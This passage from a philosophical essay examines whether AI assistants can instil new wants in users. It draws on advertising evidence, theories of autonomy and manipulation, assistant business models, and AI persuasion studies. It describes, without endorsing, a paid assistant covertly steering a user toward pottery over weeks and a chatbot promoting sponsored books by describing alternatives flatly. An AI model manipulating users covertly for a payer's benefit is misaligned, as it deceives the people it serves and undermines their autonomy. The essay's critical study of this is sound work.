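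A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. Better positions on the search page therefore had very little effect, while the conversation had a large effect. But everyone in the experiment was there to choose a free book. The chatbot changed which book they took, which is like switching brands. Nobody tested whether the chatbot could make people who don't read want to start.

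The same is true of the recommender experiments, in which people who already listened to music put prices on songs. We can't infer from large effects on choices within a category how large the effect would be on someone with no interest in the category. A person who has decided to pick a book has little at stake in choosing between two unfamiliar novels, but she would have to give up an evening every week to take up pottery.

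### How much evidence is there for new wants?

Outside medicine, economists have found mixed evidence that advertising increases total sales of a type of product. Studies have linked advertising to higher total sales of oranges and cars in the United States and of cigarettes in Britain. Others found no such link for instant coffee in Britain, and studies of American cigarettes have produced conflicting results. Neil Borden, who examined many industries in 1942, concluded that social and economic conditions set the trends in total demand and that advertising reinforced them. Even where total sales grew, some of the growth may have come from people consuming more of what they already liked.

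Later research also suggests that an advertisement's effect on sales usually fades within six to nine months. If advertising often created lasting tastes, many of the customers it attracted should have kept buying after it stopped.

Some cases look much more like the creation of a want. The diamond company De Beers began advertising diamond engagement rings in Japan in 1967, when fewer than 5 per cent of Japanese brides received one. By 1981 about 60 per cent did, the journalist Edward Jay Epstein reported in *The Atlantic* in 1982. Hardly any of these couples could have been switching brands, and they surely already knew that diamonds existed. But Japan was also growing rich quickly and adopting other Western wedding customs. Without a similar country where De Beers did not advertise, we can't tell how much of the change the campaign caused. And once half of all brides had a diamond, a couple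 might buy one because their friends had, which is the passive version of Galbraith's dependence effect.

Advertising might also create wants that people never satisfy, which wouldn't show up in sales figures. In a 2019 study, Chloe Michel, Michelle Sovinsky, Eugenio Proto and Andrew Oswald looked for signs of this in surveys of about 900,000 people in 27 European countries between 1980 and 2011. When a country's spending on advertising rose, people there tended to report lower life satisfaction in the following years. A doubling of spending was associated with a fall in satisfaction of about 3 per cent, even after the researchers allowed for changes in the economy. Galbraith's man with the demons would lead us to expect this. But nobody assigned countries to advertise more, so something else that changed at the same time could have lowered satisfaction. The surveys also had no questions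 about what people had come to want.

There is good evidence that sellers can get people to switch between similar products, especially through a chatbot, and that they can tell people about things that serve their existing goals. The evidence that they can give many people a lasting want for a new kind of thing is thin, partly because researchers have seldom looked for it, and consists mostly of histories without a comparison group. The most careful studies cover established brands of familiar products, such as soft drinks, whose makers are generally not trying to introduce people to that kind of product.

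A proper test would begin with people who have shown no interest in an activity and randomly assign some of them to weeks of exposure. It would count all participation, at any studio, for a year or more after the exposure stopped. None of the experiments on television, search or chatbots did this. An assistant's maker could run such a test more easily than any advertiser, since the assistant chooses what each user sees and can often tell from her calendar what she does next.

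## When a want is a person's own

Suppose a careful trial showed that weeks of potters' videos gave users a lasting want to do pottery. We would know what had caused the want, but not whether it was the users' own. Philosophers treat this as a question about *autonomy*, or self-government. Everybody's wants have outside influences, and it is difficult to separate influences that take a decision away from a person from those that only help to explain what she decides. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but disagree about why.

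Each main account suggests a test for whether a want is someone's own. In the pottery case, the user has no want for pottery when the assistant books the class, so the tests can apply only to a want she may have afterwards.

### Endorsing a want

A *higher-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they care which of their desires moves them to act. He imagined three drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The first hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. The second takes the drug without caring which desire moves him. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt concluded that this willing addict takes the drug freely, although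 he would have taken it in any case. By this test, a desire is a person's own if, on reflection, she wants it to be the one that moves her.

The want for the refund passes easily, unless the user has been trying to care less about money. The want for pottery passes if, by the spring, she is glad to have become keen on it.

Frankfurt's account also suggests that, before it books anything, an assistant could look for signs that the user wants to have a desire she doesn't yet have. In another of Frankfurt's examples, a doctor wants to feel a craving for a drug in order to understand his patients, though he has no desire to take it. Similarly, if a user says she wishes she cared about something besides work, an assistant that introduces her to pottery is acting on a higher-order desire she already has, but the user in the pottery case has said nothing like this.

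The paid pottery case also passes, because the campaign may leave her just as glad to be keen. Frankfurt accepted results like this. He thought that if someone had deliberately made the willing addict addicted, that person and the addict might both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. Similarly, two people who flick separate switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for a light coming on. So the want can be hers even though whoever ran the campaign is also responsible for it.

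One objection is that if a want is hers because a higher-order desire supports it, that desire seems to need support from another, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every level. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work need not ask further whether she wants to want that. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* record that Frankfurt later appealed instead to "satisfaction", meaning an absence of restlessness or resistance. Either reply stops the regress, but a successful pottery campaign would leave the user both committed and satisfied, so both replies would count the resulting want as her own.

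A more serious objection, made in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun, 1999), is that someone may have manufactured the endorsement too. Along with the videos, the assistant could show the user articles about how contented people are when they work with their hands. She would then want to do pottery and also approve of wanting it. Gerald Dworkin's account, as *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) describes it, has a condition meant to rule this out. A person must identify with her desires after critical reflection, and nothing may influence that reflection in a way that makes it alien to her. Dworkin called the second requirement *procedural independence*. It seems to exclude the articles, but a friend who praises pottery also influences her reflection, and we need some way to distinguish the friend's influence from that of the articles.

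### Learning where it came from

John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, proposed that whether a desire is autonomous depends on how it developed. On his account, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. This holds only if nothing inhibited her reflection and it was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

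To apply Christman's test to the assistant, we imagine the user learning everything that happened. In the refund case, she learns that the assistant compared two prices, and she has nothing to resist. In the pottery case, she learns that it noticed her baking and her taste for folk music and booked a free class. Most people would probably accept that, though some would hate a program drawing conclusions from their habits. In the paid pottery case, she learns that a studio paid for the booking and that the assistant had been working pottery into her mornings for weeks. Many people would have resisted that if they had seen it happening. So the test can distinguish two wants that feel the same to the person who has them.

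Her answer may depend on when she hears the story. After a year of happy Thursdays, she may forgive something she would have stopped in the second week. Christman's test concerns whether she would have resisted the want as it developed, so later gratitude doesn't settle it. She could also resent the method but decide to continue with pottery for her own reasons, which would give her want a new source.

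In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele argues that whether a want is a person's own depends partly on how they came to have it. In his example, Ann, a philosopher, has made herself hard-working over many years. Her colleague Beth is more easygoing until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Ann and Beth now want the same things and endorse them on the same grounds, so no test based only on their present states can distinguish them. Mele thinks Beth's new values are not autonomous because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. The videos bypass much less of the user's control, since the user could have skipped them or wondered why potters kept appearing. But repeated exposure can make people fond of something without their thinking about it, as with a song on the radio.

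Looking only at the past would also be a mistake. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, observed that Christman's requirement of rationality covered reflection on how the desire had developed. Christman agreed that the person should also be minimally rational in the present. For example, someone may have taken up pottery sensibly but now be unable to think clearly about how much she spends on it.

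The standard objection to historical accounts is that nobody chooses the causes of her wants. Christman himself starts from the fact that no one is self-made. Some philosophers go much further, holding that people don't govern themselves at all if causes outside their control determine what they want. These philosophers see mind control as just a vivid example of something that happens to everyone.

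A good reply draws on Strawson, who pointed out in *Freedom and Resentment* that we stop holding someone responsible because of something particular, such as a delusion, and never because we have come to believe that all behaviour has causes. Christman's test likewise allows a want to have causes and checks whether the person could accept them. For example, a woman may learn that she loves sailing entirely because her grandfather took her out every Sunday, and love it more for that reason.

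### Openness to reasons

If a user is in charge of a want, we might expect her to change it when she has good reason to. *Reasons-responsive* accounts use this to test whether the want is her own, and *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) defends one such account. The want for a refund passes if she would drop the claim on learning that the shop belongs to a friend. The want for pottery passes if she would give up the class on learning that the dust was bad for her asthma.

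The want in the paid pottery case may pass the test just as easily, because a want that began with a campaign can be as responsive to reasons as any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions an extreme version in which manipulating a person's brain makes her endorsements highly responsive to reasons. The test works better for false countdowns and other pressure, because these leave people no time to consider reasons.

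This view fits matters of taste poorly, though. No fact about clay is a reason to enjoy how it feels. Whether someone wants to go somewhere also often depends on things that aren't reasons. In the poetry experiments, for example, many students' answers depended on which question came first. If a want had to be independent of such things to be a person's own, many casual plans for an evening would not qualify.

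Othello raises a different problem. He kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful, and jealousy may have made him incapable of weighing the evidence. Yet nobody else seems to be in charge of what he does. Defenders can reply by requiring only that a person be able to reason from what she already believes and wants, and adjust her motives accordingly. Othello may pass this weaker test. But the user in the paid pottery case passes it too, because she reasons well from what she believes, even though she doesn't know about the fee.

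### Standing and options

*Relational* accounts explain autonomy partly by the people and circumstances around a person. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, describes two versions. In the causal version, relationships and surroundings help or hinder her in becoming and staying autonomous. In the constitutive version, her social standing is part of what autonomy is. Several of these accounts emphasise self-respect and self-trust, because someone who thinks her judgement is worthless can hardly form a point of view of her own.

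The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy also depends on the options a person has. He imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide little more than whether to eat now or later. However freely the man decides, he is not living an autonomous life. Together, these ideas suggest asking whether the user has worthwhile alternatives to the class and enough confidence in her own judgement to turn it down.

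The answer depends more on the user than on which of the three cases she is in. If she has friends with ideas of their own and often cancels what the assistant books, her wants can remain her own even after a good deal of promotion. If nearly everything she hears about comes through the assistant and she has lost the habit of doubting it, even the free class is worrying. The refund is less so, because she doesn't need much confidence in her own taste to judge the value of $300.

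Critics object to the constitutive version because some people knowingly choose dependence. Dworkin accepted that a person could autonomously choose to live at someone else's command. A woman who enters a strict religious order after years of thought may have few options left and little standing to argue. Telling her that her wants are therefore not her own seems both false and insulting. Defenders can answer that each of her wants may be hers even though her life now leaves her little room to act on new ones. That answer seems right, but it means a relational account is better at judging a way of living than one want for one class.

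### Wants that circumstances suppressed

So far the worry has been about wants that someone else instilled. The political theorist Jon Elster described the reverse problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and he doesn't want them. Elster called this an *adaptive preference*, one that adjusts to what is available without the person noticing. It differs from *character planning*, in which someone deliberately trains herself to be content with what she has. It also differs from a preference formed by learning, because it tends to reverse when the options change. A man who has tried both town and country and learned that he prefers the country will still prefer it when he could move back to town.

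Elster argued that the fox's not wanting the grapes can't justify keeping them from him, because he stopped wanting them only when he couldn't have them. The user's lack of interest in pottery might have a similar history. Perhaps she grew up in a house where evening classes were for other people, or spent ten years looking after a parent every evening and stopped noticing what was on. If so, a free class could give her back a choice. The earlier tests would all miss this history, because they apply only to wants that a person has, and hers never formed.

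An assistant that predicts her tastes from her past choices is likely to make the problem worse. Her record contains ten years of evenings at home, and if the assistant treats them as evidence of what she likes, it will suggest more of the same. It would leave out things that, like the fox's grapes, she stopped wanting because she couldn't have them.

But anyone with something to sell can also benefit from calling a person's indifference adaptive. Plenty of people who could go to pottery classes don't want to. If the assistant suspects that circumstances suppressed a want, it can change them a little, for example by telling her that the class is free and that someone can sit with her mother, and see whether she becomes interested. If she still says no, there is little reason left to think she secretly wants pottery.

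### Arrington and Crisp on advertising

Philosophers applied several of these ideas to advertising in the 1980s. Robert Arrington defended advertisers in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), where he imagined seeing a commercial for the hair dye Grecian Formula 16, suddenly wanting to be young again, and rushing out to buy a bottle. Following Hayek, Arrington argued that an induced desire can still be a person's own, as a taste for Satie's music is. Roger Crisp disagreed with him about four tests in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), and argued that advertising does override autonomy when it works by suggestion and repetition instead of informing people.

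| Test | Arrington | Crisp |
|---|---|---|
| Is the desire autonomous? | Usually, because buyers accept it and often come back for more | No, because most people want others not to manipulate them secretly and for no good reason |
| Is it rational? | Usually, because advertisements show how to satisfy desires that buyers already have, including the desire to feel adventurous | Not if someone induced it by methods that the buyer couldn't accept |
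| Is the choice free? | Usually, because a good reason against buying would have stopped the buyer | No, because the buyer never weighs the reasons that really move her |
| Is the buyer under control? | No, because the advertiser doesn't try to supply every condition for the sale | She can be, since an evil genius with electrodes in her brain could also make use of desires she already has |

Arrington took repeat purchases as vivid evidence that buyers accept the desire. Crisp answered that they may only mean the advertising is still working. Sales records can't settle this because they don't show what customers would have bought without the advertising, just as a log of accepted offers doesn't show what a user would have done without the offers. If the advertisements stopped and customers kept buying for a year, Crisp's explanation would look much weaker, although some of those customers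 might still object if they learned how their taste began.

Crisp's best argument uses Frankfurt's test against Arrington. People who are happy to want a product may also have a strong higher-order desire not to be manipulated "for no good reason", and that desire counts against the want being their own. The qualification is needed because theatre audiences are glad to have a skilled actor work on their feelings. But Crisp also suggests that anyone who claims not to mind manipulation may be showing how thoroughly others have manipulated her. This suggestion makes the argument very hard to refute, and it gives up the idea that a person's endorsement decides which wants are hers.

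The evidence counts against Crisp's picture of consumers as people with electrodes in their heads. Aylsworth points out in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that one of the main examples, a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold more ice cream by flashing hidden messages on the screen, was a hoax. Television advertising also does little for most familiar brands, so most viewers can still make up their own minds. The experiment with sponsored books suggests that a chatbot that tries to persuade may influence people more.

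Arrington argued that advertisers don't control buyers, because advertisements appeal to desires buyers already have, such as the desire for youth. In a footnote, Arrington conceded that advertisers who intentionally mould people's basic desires would be controlling them to that extent. This exception matters more for assistants than it did for hair dye. The campaign in the paid pottery case is at least close to it, since its purpose is to give the user a taste she doesn't have. The studio could reply that she already likes making things and that pottery is just a new way to do so. But this reply relies on a broad desire, which causes the same problem here as it did for implied wants. If already wanting something as broad as a pleasant evening were enough to show that a taste hadn't been moulded, nobody could ever count as moulding one.

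Aylsworth offers a position between the two by applying Christman's test to advertising. In one example, Ricardo tells a news site that he wants to read a wider range of views but keeps reading the same few outlets. The site then shows him advertisements that play on his unconscious wish to be attractive, suggesting that well-informed people are sexier, and he starts to read more widely. Crisp would have to object because Ricardo never decided anything. Aylsworth thinks Ricardo might accept what the site did if he found out, though he might also be appalled. Aylsworth agrees with Crisp about most advertising, since few people would accept somebody else's profit as a good reason for manipulating them.

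On this view, the same campaign could be acceptable for one user and not for another. If the user in the paid pottery case had told her assistant to use any trick to get her out of the house, she might have laughed on learning why potters kept appearing in her morning summary. But she gave no such instruction, and the campaign served the studio's purpose.

### When the assistant always goes first

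Suppose the assistant's predictions are good and nobody pays it for bookings. Each month for a year, it books a user into an activity. She enjoys all twelve and wouldn't mind learning how the assistant chose them. Her want for each activity passes the tests, even though she didn't initiate any of them.

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) discuss this sort of loss in *The Intercepted Self*, arguing that generative AI increasingly "anticipates, i.e. intercepts, our initiatives". On their view, people become who they are and form their preferences through what they do and whom they deal with, so a self is not a fixed set of preferences that a program could look up. An assistant that acts before its user does takes over part of that process.

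They see two ways this could go wrong. An assistant may feed a user's existing preferences, which makes her easier to predict but makes it harder for her to notice that she has begun to want something else. Or it may exploit the fact that her preferences can change, and keep trying new ways to hold her attention. They also doubt that people will fully own what an assistant plans for them. The user may blame the assistant if the pottery course goes badly, or feel that she had little to do with it if it goes well. Finally, they suggest that very accurate prediction could make people feel that their lives are less open. These are conjectures about future assistants, and the paper includes no measurements of them.

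The man who joined a choir after overhearing a rehearsal hadn't planned to hear it, just as the user hadn't planned her pottery booking. He asked to join, though, while she only had to leave the booking in her calendar. She may end up enjoying pottery as much as he enjoys singing, but he also got some practice in noticing that he wanted something and acting on it.

The obvious reply is that starting things takes attention, and people have a limited amount of it. Schiller and colleagues concede that an assistant that skips the steps between a goal and its result could be a great advantage, because each step is a chance to get distracted. Someone who no longer has to search her email for an address may have more time to think about where she wants to go. People also delegate to each other without becoming less themselves, and few would consider a novelist less independent because someone else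 does her tax return.

The reply is strongest for people who have trouble starting things. In *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, London, Razin and colleagues (2023) consider users with mild cognitive impairment. To get help from an ordinary assistant, a forgetful person must foresee what she will forget, work out when she will need a reminder and set it up, which takes the abilities she is losing. An assistant that acts unprompted could let her carry on with her own plans and live independently for longer. London and colleagues also warn that people who hand over tasks may lose their sense of agency and some of their skills, and that users may start to fit their goals to what the assistant can do.

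These benefits come mostly from giving a person the means to something she already wants. The refund does this, since the user gets her $300 without spending an evening on the shop's price-match policy. The free pottery class takes up an evening and also supplies the purpose. The loss is small if this happens once. Friends do the same for each other all the time, and a user who has no idea what to do with her evenings isn't exercising much initiative for an assistant to take away. The danger comes from the twelve bookings, and it grows as the assistant becomes more accurate, because a user whose assistant is often wrong has to keep thinking for herself.

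It would also make the assistant's job harder. The best evidence of what a user wants on her own is what she does without prompting. If she stops starting things, the assistant's only new evidence of her taste is how she responds to its own guesses about what she would like.

A company could find out whether this happens by switching off unprompted suggestions for a random group of users and counting, over a year, how many activities people in each group looked for by themselves. The result would need careful interpretation, since a woman who has stopped looking for evening classes may have stopped because she already does pottery on Thursdays.

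## When influence on a person's wants is manipulation

Many people would call the paid pottery campaign manipulation, but few would say the same of twelve bookings a year, even though those might weaken a user's habit of starting things. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion, which leaves a person no reasonable alternative, and from rational persuasion, which gives her reasons to weigh. Many influences are neither, including nagging, flattery, guilt trips and dressing well for an interview, and philosophers disagree about which of them are manipulation and why.

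None of the leading definitions counts the refund as manipulation, since the user has a good reason to claim it and decides for herself. The definitions differ on whether the pottery example is manipulation.

### Four definitions

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, such as a cognitive bias or a private fear. The influence is hidden if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

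By this definition, the free class is probably not manipulation, because the booking is visible in her calendar and a liking for baking is not a weakness. The booking does rely a little on inertia, since leaving it in place is easier than cancelling it. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria may manipulate its customers by putting healthy food at eye level, but a calendar entry is much easier to notice than the height of a shelf. The paid campaign is manipulation, because it exploits people's tendency to like what is familiar and nothing on the user's screen reveals the plan. It might not be if the assistant told her the truth whenever she asked why she kept seeing potters, since she could then easily find out about the plan.

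Nagging is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be covert. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle describes a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why, yet people commonly call this manipulation. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt to do it covertly. That may be true of guilt-tripping, but a teenager who repeatedly asks for a phone isn't trying to hide anything.

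On Noggle's own account, from 1996, manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. Iago manipulates Othello by making him suspicious without cause. The free class isn't manipulation if the forecast is honest, because wanting to make pots isn't a faulty desire. In the paid case, the want may be equally sound, but the campaign draws the user's attention to pottery because of a fee and not because pottery matters more to her than printmaking, so it is manipulation. Oddly, the 1996 version uses the influencer's own ideals, so a studio owner who sincerely believed that nothing deserves more attention than pottery could run the same campaign without manipulating anyone.

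Emotional blackmail is a problem for this account. A man tells his girlfriend that he will sulk if she goes out without him. She rightly believes him and reasonably wants to avoid a miserable weekend. None of her beliefs or feelings is faulty, but he seems to have manipulated her. Noggle revised the theory in 2025 to cover such cases, proposing that pressure is manipulative when it works by getting people to act against their own better judgement.

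The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This makes manipulation a matter of degree. If the assistant explains why it booked the free class and the user has several days to think about it, the booking is hardly manipulative. It is slightly more so if the entry appears without explanation and she goes because it is there. The paid campaign is much more manipulative, because repeated exposure can influence her without her thinking much about it.

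A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is a counterexample to Sunstein's definition. It may give smokers no new information and work through disgust, but it is not obviously manipulative. The definition also fits unformed wants poorly, because people don't reason their way into enjoying the feel of clay. The man who overheard a choir didn't deliberate before he wanted to join. If a friend had taken him there hoping the music would move him, she would have bypassed his deliberation too, but most people would call that a kindness.

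Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes open but always careless, meaning that manipulators disregard whether their method shows people reasons to do what the manipulators want. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls this disregard "indifference" instead, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

On Klenk's view, the paid campaign is manipulation if the studio chose the videos only because they work. Whether recommending the free class is manipulation depends on how the developers built the assistant. The assistant isn't manipulating the user if it looks for activities she would have reason to value and tells her what it found. But it could be manipulating her if it picks whatever message she is most likely to accept, even though nobody has hidden anything or made money.

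Klenk's definition also seems to cover some harmless behaviour. Suppose a clinic pays a doctor a bonus for each patient who quits smoking. The doctor hands out an accurate leaflet because it gets results, and doesn't care whether patients understand it. Patients who read it and quit have acted for good reasons, so it would be strange to say the doctor manipulated them.

The paid campaign counts as manipulation under all four definitions, with small reservations, but the free class is clearly acceptable only if the assistant explains itself and chose the class for the user's sake. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice it is often better to ask which feature of an influence prompts the complaint, and whether that feature is objectionable. In the paid case, the main features prompting complaint are the secret fee and the weeks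 of selective attention.

The studio can't excuse putting pottery first in the morning summary by saying that the assistant has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of excuse with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door so that he misses his interview.

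### Does the motive matter if the suggestion is identical?

Suppose two assistants each tell a user, "There's a free pottery class on Thursday, and I think you'd love it." One says this because of a forecast about her, and the other because a studio pays for bookings. She reads the same words and attends the same class either way, so the motive may seem irrelevant to her.

Whether the assistant is paid does affect what she can infer from the message. Suppose 20 of every 100 users would love a pottery class. The unpaid assistant writes only to the 20 it predicts are most likely to love the class, and 14 of them do. The paid assistant writes to all 100, and 20 love it. A user who hears from the unpaid assistant therefore has a 70 per cent chance of loving the class, compared with 20 per cent for a user who hears from the paid one. This difference would disappear if the paid assistant were as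 selective as the unpaid one, but the user can't see how many others received the message.

People react to motives when they learn about them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the notice beside it varied.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
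|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A label stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label probably failed because almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI even without it. The fuller notice halved the effect, but it revealed several things at once, including that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from revealing the motive alone.

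Disclosure worked less well in Salvi and colleagues' experiment on sponsored books, where more than half of the shoppers who received a warning and saw labels still chose a sponsored book. A "Sponsored" label describes the book, whereas the fuller notice in the British experiment described what the chatbot was doing and how. For the pottery class, "the studio pays us for bookings" might therefore be less effective than "we have been showing you potters for three weeks so that you would say yes".

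It is also unclear whether a program has motives. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it, but an assistant trained to get its suggestions accepted can learn to steer people without anyone planning it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, suggests focusing on non-accidental influence instead. An influence can be non-accidental because training strengthened whatever produced it. On that approach, we need to know what the assistant's developers rewarded and who pays them, rather than what the assistant wants.

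### Who pays the assistant

On an earnings call on 21 October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would build tools that earn fees on transactions Muse helps to bring about. He expected businesses to pay these fees (Sunny K S, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI*), while most people would use Muse free and some would subscribe for more. Meta usually builds a large audience before trying to make money, but Zuckerberg wanted to start sooner with Muse because it is expensive to run and people already shop through it.

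This is compatible with Meta's promise at launch to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems. Constantin reported that Meta also planned a confidential version in which the company can't see what happens in a user's workspace. Both measures concern where the user's information goes, but a fee can influence what Muse suggests even if none of that information leaves Muse.

Fees reward some kinds of help more than others, though they don't force an assistant to favour any. If every studio pays the same fee, Meta earns more from a booking than from an evening at home, but has no reason to prefer one studio to another. If the fees differ, it has a reason to prefer the studio that pays most. Either way, Meta has less reason to help with the refund, which costs a shop $300 and brings in no sale. Subscriptions create an opposing incentive, because a user who feels cheated can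 cancel.

Sunny K S points out that businesses will need to distinguish additional sales from those that would have happened anyway. If they manage this and pay only for additional sales, an assistant earns nothing for rebooking the hotel where a user always stays. It earns money by telling her about something new, moving her from one seller to another, or giving her a want she didn't have. A fee that is fairer to businesses could therefore increase the reward for creating wants.

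Meta's rivals face similar incentives. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee and said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. In January 2026 it announced that it would test advertisements for Americans on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, and promised they wouldn't influence the answers. Google announced in 2025 that it was bringing advertisements to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine.

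### The intention economy

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn argue that such plans are the start of a new kind of market, in which companies that used to compete for people's attention will compete for their intentions. People tell chatbots what they are planning, in ordinary language and often before they have decided. A company could record this, forecast what each person will do, and sell businesses the chance to influence it. Since people form plans partly by talking about them, the company could also use the conversation to steer users towards whatever a business had paid it to promote, as happens on a small scale in the paid pottery case.

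The phrase "intention economy" is older and originally meant almost the opposite. In his 2012 book *The Intention Economy*, the journalist Doc Searls imagined customers announcing what they wanted and sellers competing to supply it. Someone looking for a pottery class might be glad if her assistant told five studios and brought back their offers. On this view, whether a market for intentions is dangerous depends on who controls the information.

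The argument also moves quickly from forecasting intentions to changing them. Search engines have sold advertisements based on the intentions people state in their searches for more than twenty years, and eBay's experiment found that such advertisements may add very little to sales. A business that buys a forecast that a woman is about to book a hotel hasn't made her want one. Chaudhary and Penn's warning about steering depends on how well chatbots can influence people, and the evidence that they do this well in everyday life is weak. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but finds no evidence of a comparable effect outside them.

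### How strong the influence is

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, in text conversations about British policies. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote, because when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

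The AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, people gave away about 7p more of a £1 bonus after talking to the fundraisers and 21p more after talking to the AI.

Both effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers found no effect on a new decision about donating.

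These conversations were open attempts to change people's minds, whereas the paid pottery campaign is gradual and covert. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to the campaign by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

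Timing may explain some of that gap. The persuasive conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The covert chatbot also had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas an assistant that writes the morning summary can bring up pottery every day and then make the booking itself. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a few weeks of potters' videos would have much effect on most users.

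Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns against confusing persuasion with manipulation, since persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. That distinction is harder to apply when an AI makes dozens of claims in 15 minutes. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

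### From opinions to wants

These experiments can show how far a conversation changes what people report, how long the change lasts and whether a warning weakens it, but they can't show that a conversation would give someone a taste for pottery. A person can come to agree with a policy in ten minutes without giving anything up, but she would have to give up an evening a week to take up pottery. There are also fewer reasons to offer when the question is one of taste.

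An AI's effect on people's opinions is not a good guide to its effect on their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by about 20 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting people to sign.

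The AI changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but most of the signatures it got came from existing supporters, who needed only a prompt to act. An assistant might do equally well with a user who has been meaning to try pottery for years. The user in the pottery case has no such intention, so she is more like the people who were hardest to persuade to act.

The experiment on sponsored books comes closest to measuring a want, because shoppers could keep the book they chose or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, and shoppers the chatbot had pushed towards sponsored books were no more likely than the rest to take the money. Salvi and colleagues see this as evidence of genuine conviction. It could also mean that many of the books suited people about equally well.

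The chatbot promoted sponsored books most effectively by adding warnings about the other books or describing them flatly, rather than by praising the sponsored ones. An assistant could promote pottery in the same way, by writing three lively sentences about the studio and only "printmaking, Tuesdays, bring an apron" about the alternative. Each statement could be true, so the user would have no single claim to object to.

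Salvi and colleagues then told everyone which books they had been promoting and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with 1 point among people who had used the search page. Most of those who had kept a book still chose it over the dollar after learning about the manipulation.

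## Whether fulfilling a want that one has caused does the person good

Whether an act benefits a person is a separate question from whether it manipulates her, since someone can be manipulated into choosing a book and still be better off for having it. Benefit depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call *well-being*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* defines this as what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good only as a means, as money is.

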